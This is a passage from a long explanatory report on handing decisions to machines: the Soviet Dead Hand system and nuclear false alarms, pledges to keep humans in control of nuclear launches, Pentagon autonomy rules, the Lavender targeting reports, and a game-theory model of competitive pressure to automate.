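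Thompson, the *Wired* journalist, told KPBS (2009) that the radar might have picked up a flock of geese, and that a leader with Perimeter doesn't need to respond immediately. Soviet generals may have needed persuading even more than the political leaders did. Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a 2016 paper for the American research organisation RAND, that the system was meant to make the generals confident enough of retaliation to accept it instead of launching on warning or striking first.

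The argument is good, but it depends on what the leader believes and wants. He has to trust a system that nobody could test in a real nuclear attack. He also has to accept a weaker retaliation, since Perimeter could launch only the missiles that survived the attack. A leader who wanted to use the whole arsenal would still lose a great deal by waiting.

### What people did in earlier false alarms

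The best-known false alarms are not a direct test of this argument, because two of the three happened in the United States and the third came before Perimeter went on duty. They do show how close people came to firing when they had no such system.

On 9 November 1979 a training tape ran by mistake on the computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Displays showed a large Soviet strike. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

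The alarms of June 1980 came from a feature that engineers had added to make the system more reliable. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the lines were working. The number should have been zero, but a faulty chip costing 47 cents began inserting the digit 2 at random. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed on 3 June:

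| Time (a.m.) | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | 2 submarine missiles at Strategic Air Command, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | Bomber crews boarded and started their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | The display cleared | NORAD reported no attack; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37–2:39 | 200 submarine missiles at the Pentagon | The duty officer there called a conference |
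| 2:49–2:51 | | He raised it to a higher level; a command aircraft took off in the Pacific |
| 2:58 | | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

Soon after the first conference began, a display showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. By then every command post thought the data were wrong, according to a Senate report, but the alert continued for almost 20 minutes. Three days later, the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

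According to the reconstruction, the fault lay in the crews' checklists, which had no entry for a display that nobody trusted. Even so, the officers were far from launching anything. The president would have joined only at a third, higher level of conference, which nobody called.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the new Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the computer reported an American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The Soviets had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out stray sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors.

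Petrov's crew checked the computers and found no fault, but they couldn't see any missiles in the satellite's pictures. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and gave false alarms. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Petrov made the right judgement under a lot of pressure, and many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Forden and colleagues called the incident "all but disastrous", but Podvig, one of those colleagues, now thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. There were three more command centres above Petrov's, and the alarm had apparently gone automatically to the highest of them, at the General Staff. Podvig thinks the most that anyone there could have done was send the preliminary command and wait for explosions. No document shows what the General Staff would have done if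 Petrov had confirmed the attack.

The Cuban missile crisis is a harder test than 1983, when relations were tense but the two countries were not in the middle of a confrontation. On 28 October 1962 an American radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. Somebody had been running a software test that simulated such a launch just as a satellite came into view, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018). The warning reached Strategic Air Command, but waiting settled the question because nobody detected an explosion. Perimeter's supporters wanted leaders to wait for a detonation in the same way.

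The best-known alarm since Perimeter entered service came in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident. Podvig doubts this, and there is no evidence that Perimeter affected anyone's actions.

In all these cases people waited, mostly without a Dead Hand to reassure them. Their restraint is encouraging, but it weakens the case for the Dead Hand, which can't prevent many mistaken launches if leaders were unlikely to order them anyway.

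### A model with invented numbers

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. **All the numbers in it are invented**, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that the chance of a serious false alarm during a crisis is 0.1, and that leaders who receive one fire with a chance of 0.2. Without Perimeter, the risk of an accidental war in that crisis is

*0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02*

Now suppose that Perimeter persuades leaders to wait in 80 per cent of the cases in which they would have fired. The risk from false alarms falls to 0.004. But there is also a chance of 0.3 that somebody switches Perimeter on during the crisis, and some chance, *q*, that it then launches missiles when there has been no American attack. The total is

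*0.004 + 0.3 × q*

This total is lower than 0.02 only if *q* is less than 0.016 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.053. If *q* is 0.01, the total is 0.007, and Perimeter has reduced the risk by about two thirds. If *q* is 0.1, the total is 0.034, and Perimeter has increased the risk by 70%.

A mistaken launch in one out of every 19 crises in which Perimeter was switched on would be an appalling record, so on these numbers Perimeter looks like an improvement. But the result depends heavily on how ready the leaders were to fire:

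| Chance that leaders fire on a false alarm | Risk without Perimeter | Remaining false-alarm risk with it | Perimeter helps only if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.053 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 |

The last row is closer to Podvig's description of Soviet plans, and it requires Perimeter to be 20 times as reliable as the first.

The model also favours Perimeter by assuming that leaders wait in 80 per cent of cases, even though the system is on in only 30 per cent of crises. That makes sense if they can switch it on when the alarm arrives. If it reassures them only when it is already on, and false alarms are equally likely whether it is on or off, the benefit shrinks to 30 per cent of its original size and the threshold in the first row drops from 0.053 to 0.016.

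### How Perimeter could launch by mistake

Barrett's paper breaks *q* into parts using a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with an accident and works backwards through its possible causes. At an "and" gate, all the causes have to occur together. At an "or" gate, one is enough. In Barrett's tree, a mistaken launch by Perimeter requires all of the following:

- Russia has a working system.
- Its leaders believe they are in a crisis or a war, and switch the system on.
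- The sensors register what looks like a nuclear explosion near Moscow, at about the same time as the command links fail.
- The operator lets the launch go ahead.

The apparent explosion could come from a meteor or a terrorist's nuclear bomb. The links might fail because of a technical fault, a crime or a cyberattack.

Barrett assigns no probabilities to any of this, so we can't tell from the tree whether *q* is above or below the threshold. The tree does show which combinations to worry about. Requiring two signs of an attack gives much less protection if one event can cause both than if they are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an apparent nuclear explosion during a crisis is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that the links fail at the same time is 1 in 100. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But a bomb near Moscow would probably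 cut the links as well, so the chance of both would be close to 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

In one of Barrett's scenarios, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington during a crisis and, two minutes later, another in the Moscow region. The officer in the bunker feels the blast, sees that the sensors have registered a nuclear explosion and finds that the links to headquarters are down. All his information is correct, but it doesn't tell him who attacked, and he doesn't know about the Washington explosion. A Chinese strike on Moscow could mislead him in the same way, since it would probably hit communications too.

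Meteors are a much smaller worry. Barrett cites an estimate that about one asteroid a year explodes with a force of at least 20 kilotons, roughly that of the Nagasaki bomb. If these explosions are spread evenly over the planet, one should occur within 50 kilometres of Moscow about every 65,000 years. To trigger the Dead Hand, it would also have to happen in a crisis and coincide with a loss of communications, and a meteor gives off no nuclear radiation. But satellites can mistake a meteor for a bomb. In October 1990 American satellites recorded an explosion over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Pentagon took months to work out that it was an asteroid.

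A crisis makes several of these failures more likely at once, because communication channels may be overloaded and an enemy may be attacking them electronically. Barrett warns that Perimeter's operators could interpret an American cyberattack on Russian command systems, or an electromagnetic pulse, as part of a nuclear strike. People switch Perimeter on only in a crisis, so it would be in use when its links were least reliable.

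Even the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 is below every threshold in the table, before allowing for an operator who might refuse. A terrorist bomb or a meteor is therefore probably too unlikely to outweigh the benefit of waiting, unless leaders would almost never have fired on a false alarm. Ordinary faults are harder to judge, because a fault tree includes only the causes its author has thought of. Few people in 1979 would have listed a cheap chip that wrongly output the digit 2. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody outside Russia knows whether they met that goal.

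### Would the crew have stopped a mistake?

A crew probably had to take the last step, so a false reading alone would not have been enough to start a war. But Thompson (2009) notes that the officer in the bunker would be surrounded by evidence that an enemy had just destroyed his country. He would also have a checklist, "and soldiers are trained to follow checklists." When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

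Officers have not always followed procedure when they doubted a warning or an order. In June 1980, American officers kept following procedures after they had stopped believing the display. But in the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig writes that only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake.

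The officers at those centres could consider whether the order made sense, and presumably ask somebody. Petrov had pictures to compare with the computer's report and a telephone to his superiors, while Perimeter's crew would have had neither. But they would have had more time. The officer in Barrett's scenario has an hour to decide, and he doesn't need to launch before incoming missiles land. He could spend the hour waiting to see whether there were more explosions, as there almost certainly would be in a real American attack.

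The crew was therefore probably a weaker safeguard than Petrov, but still worth having. Perimeter seems more likely to have reduced the risk of accidental war than increased it, as long as Soviet leaders seriously considered launching on warning. If they always meant to wait for explosions, it prevented few launches on false warnings. They had adopted that plan more than ten years before Perimeter went on duty, so they evidently didn't need Perimeter to make waiting acceptable.

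### Why keep it secret?

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and fails to tell anyone, which defeats its purpose. Critics have made the same objection to Perimeter. An enemy who doesn't know that retaliation is guaranteed has no extra reason to hold back.

Thompson gave KPBS several explanations for why the Soviets kept the Dead Hand secret. They were so secretive that they didn't even tell their own arms negotiators. They also feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system. And its main purpose, he said, was to prevent a launch on a false warning, so only Soviet leaders needed to know about it.

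This answers part of the objection, because a system can reassure its owners without deterring anyone else. But keeping it secret gave up any deterrent effect it might have had. Some Soviet officials evidently saw this. Podvig describes documents from the 1980s that discuss switching the system to an automatic mode in a threatening period and notifying the adversary that it was on. The leadership didn't support the idea, and according to the documents, the system never operated that way.

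Deterrence concerns deliberate attacks, not accidents, but secrecy can also make accidents more likely. American planners who didn't know about Perimeter couldn't know that cutting Moscow's communications in a crisis would meet one of its conditions for launch.

### American and British alternatives

Other nuclear powers had the same problem and relied more on people to solve it. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no way to consult the president. His successors kept versions of this policy, known as *predelegation*. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force also had a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general on board who could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground.

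The Americans also had command rockets. Their Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991, could broadcast a recorded launch order from space for up to half an hour. But a crew had to launch the rocket, and the bomber, submarine and missile crews who heard the message had to check it and carry it out themselves. Perimeter bypassed such crews, so they could not have stopped a mistake made in the bunker.

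The American arrangement was looser in another respect. Perimeter gave its crew authority only after sensors had registered nuclear explosions, while an American commander with predelegated authority had to judge for himself whether the country was under attack. If he had lost contact with Washington during an alarm like the one in June 1980, he would not have had to wait for a detonation.

The United States also kept the option of firing before Soviet warheads landed. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that the time pressure this creates could lead a president to respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. It proposes a delayed response instead, called "decide under attack". Like Perimeter, this is meant to let a leader wait, but it has no automatic system to take over.

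Each new British prime minister writes letters by hand telling the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and leaving the decision to the commander.

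The commander, like Perimeter's crew, has to infer from silence that the government is gone. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. But a submarine at sea is very hard to find, so the commander doesn't have to act before a second wave of missiles arrives, and can spend days listening before opening the safe.

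## Where have governments kept the decision with people?

Under Britain's system of handwritten letters, a prime minister and a submarine commander decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and no machine decides any part of it. At least four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, including Britain, have said publicly that people will keep control of this decision. Governments have agreed on much less about other weapons.

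### Promises about nuclear weapons

In June 2022, Britain promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That summer, Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

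The word "informing" matters because a president who approves a strike may depend entirely on what computers report. Satellites and radars already detect launches automatically, so the word can't mean that people do all the informing. None of the three governments specified how much time or what information the person must have. These are also statements of policy, which a later government can drop on its own.

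Congress supported the American promise in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, declaring that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The declaration carries no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it. Another Senate bill, S.4784, would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

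Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, so its agreement was a real diplomatic step. But the statement is narrower than the 2022 promises, which also cover the information behind the decision.

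### Does the US–China AI dialogue cover nuclear command?

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the Chinese summary of the meeting affirmed that AI must stay under human control. The American summary announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The passages from both summaries quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* don't mention nuclear command, and the article says the arrangements have no enforcement or verification.

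Experts had asked for more. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines to stop AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wanted only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Neither the US nor China has officially endorsed these ideas, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson also recommended in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of any incident affecting nuclear command quickly reach both leaders, but this was not an agreed rule.

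After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. A nuclear strike would count as a major operation. But the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it could describe a president who weighs the evidence for an hour or a technician who switches on a program.

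### What Russia has said

In January 2022 Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in affirming that nobody can win a nuclear war or should ever fight one. Each country also said it would strengthen its measures against "unauthorised or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* reproduces the text in Spanish. The pledge doesn't rule out an automatic launch that a government had planned and switched on, because such a launch would be neither unauthorised nor unintended.

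In Shenzhen, Putin, Trump and Xi repeated the line about nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. None of the four points listed in HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* concerns human control. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

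Russia doesn't appear to have made a public promise like the American, British and French ones. It may still keep a person in the loop, since Perimeter probably has a crew.

On 31 July 2025, Medvedev used the Dead Hand's reputation as a threat in an online argument over Trump's deadline for a ceasefire in Ukraine. Trump had called him a "failed former President" who should watch his words. Medvedev told Trump to remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump announced that he was moving two submarines, but didn't say whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin's spokesman later played down the exchange and urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

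### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need a Dead Hand of its own. They worried mainly about what they called "attack-time compression". The American command system dates from the Cold War, when leaders could expect up to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by long-range missiles. Newer weapons could arrive much sooner, perhaps before a president could assess the warning and order a response.

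They suggested that it might be necessary to build an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" (quoted in Klare, 2020, *‘Skynet’ Revisited*). People would still choose the responses, but before the attack.

The system Lowther and McGiffin proposed could have delegated more to machines than the Soviet system, Perimeter, did. Perimeter waited for signs of nuclear explosions and then probably left the launch to a crew. The passage from Lowther and McGiffin emphasises speed and mentions neither safeguard. If their system had acted on warning alone, a false alarm like the one in June 1980 could have started a war.

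Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea that September. He called himself the department's strongest supporter of AI, but made an exception for nuclear command. "My immediate answer is, 'No. We do not,'" he said of the article. According to Klare, one reason he gave was that using nuclear weapons is "the ultimate human decision". The other was "the immaturity of technology today", which would no longer apply if the technology got good enough.

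Like Wiener, Klare objects that a learning system would have to train on simulated wars, and he adds that simulations can't accurately predict how leaders would behave. Opponents could also deceive the system with false data. If several countries secretly installed such systems, each might mistake the others' precautions for preparations for attack and respond in kind, leading to a "flash war" like the Flash Crash.

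Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, but automation is a poor solution to it. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that an enemy would struggle to find, so a president doesn't have to fire within minutes to retaliate. The submarines still need an order if the president is dead, but predelegation can provide one. Also, the shortest flight times Klare mentions, about five minutes, are for missiles that fly hundreds of kilometres, not for those that cross an ocean.

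The American government didn't adopt the proposal, and three years later it promised the opposite. But Klare thinks people could keep the final say and still lose much of their influence. The Pentagon was building a network to combine sensor data for its conventional forces and eventually to suggest responses. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the network was "intertwined" with nuclear command. A president might then choose freely but depend on software for both the list of options and the picture of the attack.

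### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American limit on autonomy in conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told a meeting in Geneva in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that the right level would vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

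It does require realistic testing and extra scrutiny from senior officials. Three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Several kinds of weapon can skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle
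- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

Phalanx would not need the senior reviews, nor would a drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked, but a new weapon like the Harpy would. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop notes that the directive does not cover cyber weapons.

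Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Both descriptions are fair, because the directive makes building a weapon that chooses its own targets slower and more visible, but senior officials can still approve one.

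The rules are now being revised. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published it by early December. A week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would manage the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

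Congress may write part of the directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. A defence secretary could not then delete the phrase, but would still have wide freedom to interpret it. Another draft measure, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the Pentagon to give notice when it waives the directive's rules.

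Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to field these weapons faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and its planners want it operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planners wrote that if Congress doesn't grant the command the powers it wants, the defence secretary can delegate existing ones.

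Officials also don't always seem to follow the Pentagon's softer guidance. Congress's auditors surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

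### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without people. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either, but insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

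By 1 October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). But in November, Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was using Claude in the war with Iran.

In June the White House also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). A government has good reason to want this, because a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would be dangerous. But a company then can't withdraw its software if it thinks the military is acting wrongly. Anthropic's refusal is evidence that some developers will turn down this kind of work, though the Pentagon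 can look for another supplier.

### The votes in New York and the talks in Geneva

Most governments want an international treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States joined the opponents when a General Assembly committee voted on a similar resolution in November 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). These resolutions put pressure on governments but aren't legally binding.

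Detailed talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. A review conference in 2021 failed to agree to start treaty negotiations because Russia, the United States and others objected, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

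The next review conference, in November 2026, made slightly more progress. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones that can finish an attack on their own, was among the countries that supported a treaty or were open to one, as LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) notes.

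The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to draft an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest, regretted a missed opportunity. The agreement to start drafting is progress after more than ten years of discussion, but it doesn't yet prevent any country from building autonomous weapons.

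### Twenty seconds for each name

Even when a person must approve every target, that person may have very little to do. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli military system. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza.

The officers said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in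 their ranks.

At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list would take

*37,000 × 20 s = 740,000 s ≈ 206 hours*

or about five working weeks for one person. If one name in ten was wrong throughout, the list contained about 3,700 people with a loose connection to the groups or none. Checking that a target is male can catch the wrong person answering a phone, but it can't reveal that a man on the list is not a militant. The number of people killed because of such errors is unknown, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

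The army denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the army's rules.

The two accounts contradict each other about what the software did. Their descriptions of the human checks may be compatible, because the army described what analysts were required to do and the officers described what they did. The officers were few and anonymous, but their accounts of their own work were specific and broadly consistent, and could expose them to blame. The army has not released records that would settle the matter.

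If the officers are right, a person approved every strike but lacked enough information to judge whether the attack was lawful, so the approval failed Horowitz and Scharre's test of meaningful control. A database like this would also probably fall outside a directive on weapon systems, because it only supplies names. American lawmakers have noticed this gap, and a House draft of the defence bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

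### Which limits are binding?

| Limit | Force | Can outsiders check it? | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French promises, 2022 | National policy | No | Keep control of nuclear decisions and of key steps in informing them |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political | No | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Unwritten | No | Be "involved" in major operations |
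| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can revise it | Partly, by Congress | Exercise "appropriate" judgement |

The directive is the only one of these that officials must obey today, and it is among the vaguest about what the person does. The Biden–Xi statement is clearer, but neither country can check that the other is keeping to it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer or a program would send the launch order. The 1984 Perimeter exercise looked like an ordinary missile test to American intelligence. Even if inspectors watched a launch drill, a government could change the software after they left.

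The nuclear promises are still evidence that governments don't always hand more decisions to machines. Soviet commanders apparently turned down an automatic trigger that their engineers had designed, and Shanahan dismissed the American version within weeks. Both did so without a treaty, and no government is known to let a machine decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon. But leaders lose little by keeping this decision, since they have strong reasons not to let anyone else start a nuclear war. In Geneva, the United States and Russia refused a binding limit that might have deprived them of a military advantage.

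## Why do people hand over decisions, and can they still step in?

Gaining an advantage over a rival is only one of the reasons why people hand decisions to machines. The cases so far suggest at least five:

- speed, when people cannot react in time, as when Phalanx fires at a missile seconds away from a ship
- competition, when anyone who waits for a person loses to somebody who doesn't, as in the trading races in London
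- cost, when a machine can do the work of many people, as with Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software
- credible threats, when an enemy might doubt that anyone would really retaliate, as when Soviet officials discussed announcing that Perimeter was in automatic mode
- relief from responsibility, when nobody wants to give the order, as with Brezhnev, whose hand shook over the button in an exercise

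Speed and cost are the easiest reasons to document. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an American Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

There is much less evidence about threats and responsibility as motives, because they depend on what leaders privately wanted. The Soviet leadership didn't support the plan to announce an automatic mode. Brezhnev's fear suggests he would have welcomed some relief, but it doesn't show that anyone built Perimeter to provide it.

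### Competition as a game

Competition can push people to delegate even when all of them would prefer not to. Suppose two trading firms each choose between going slow, with a person approving every order, and going fast, with a program that trades by itself. The table shows what each firm earns, with A's earnings first:

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
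| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A earns 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A earns 2 by going fast and 1 by going slow. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each by going slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to go slow doesn't help, because each firm would earn more by breaking it. A penalty can help if it is large enough. If going fast costs a firm a penalty *p*, going slow is better against a slow rival when

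*3 > 4 − p*

and against a fast rival when

*1 > 2 − p*

Both are true when *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm that goes fast against a slow rival earns 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by going slow. Both firms therefore go slow, and neither pays the penalty.

The regulator also has to impose the penalty reliably. If it catches half of the firms that go fast, a fine of 4 is enough to make both firms go slow, because a fast firm then pays 2 on average. If it catches only one in five, a fast firm pays 0.8 on average, and both firms will still go fast.

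Firms that meet repeatedly might manage without a regulator. Each could threaten to go fast forever if the other ever does. Breaking the agreement then earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If *c* is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

*3 ÷ (1 − c) ≥ 4 + 2c ÷ (1 − c)*

which simplifies to *c* ≥ 0.5. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

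### Which cases fit the game?

The London trading races fit it well, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose money to faster ones. Autonomous weapons fit fairly well too. Governments can't reliably inspect each other's software, so it would be hard to notice that a country had removed the human from the loop, let alone punish it.

The start of the First World War is a more doubtful case. Richard Danzig told Breaking Defense that railways and telegraphs let the great powers deploy huge armies quickly, which put pressure on leaders to strike first. He sees similar pressure today with cyber weapons, which may stop working as soon as the enemy fixes the flaw they exploit.

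However, some of those governments may have preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. Suppose each side gets 4 if both wait, and a side that strikes first gets only 3. Waiting is then the best response to an enemy who waits, so reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. In the original game, reassurance achieves nothing because each side would exploit it. Whether the players need a treaty with penalties or just better communication therefore depends on what they want.

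The game is a poor model of nuclear command. The United States rejected an American Dead Hand without asking Russia to give up Perimeter, whereas a player in the game would never choose to be the only slow one. American submarines could retaliate even after a slow decision, so being slow was much less of a disadvantage than the game assumes.

Competition doesn't explain the large sale in the Flash Crash either, since no rival forced Waddell & Reed to sell without a price limit. A ship's crew facing a missile has to respond quickly whether or not the enemy uses automation, so an agreement to go slow wouldn't help them.

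### Experiments on choosing an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people often don't delegate even when it pays, contrary to what the game assumes. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used real application files to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates. They then chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentile points of the truth.

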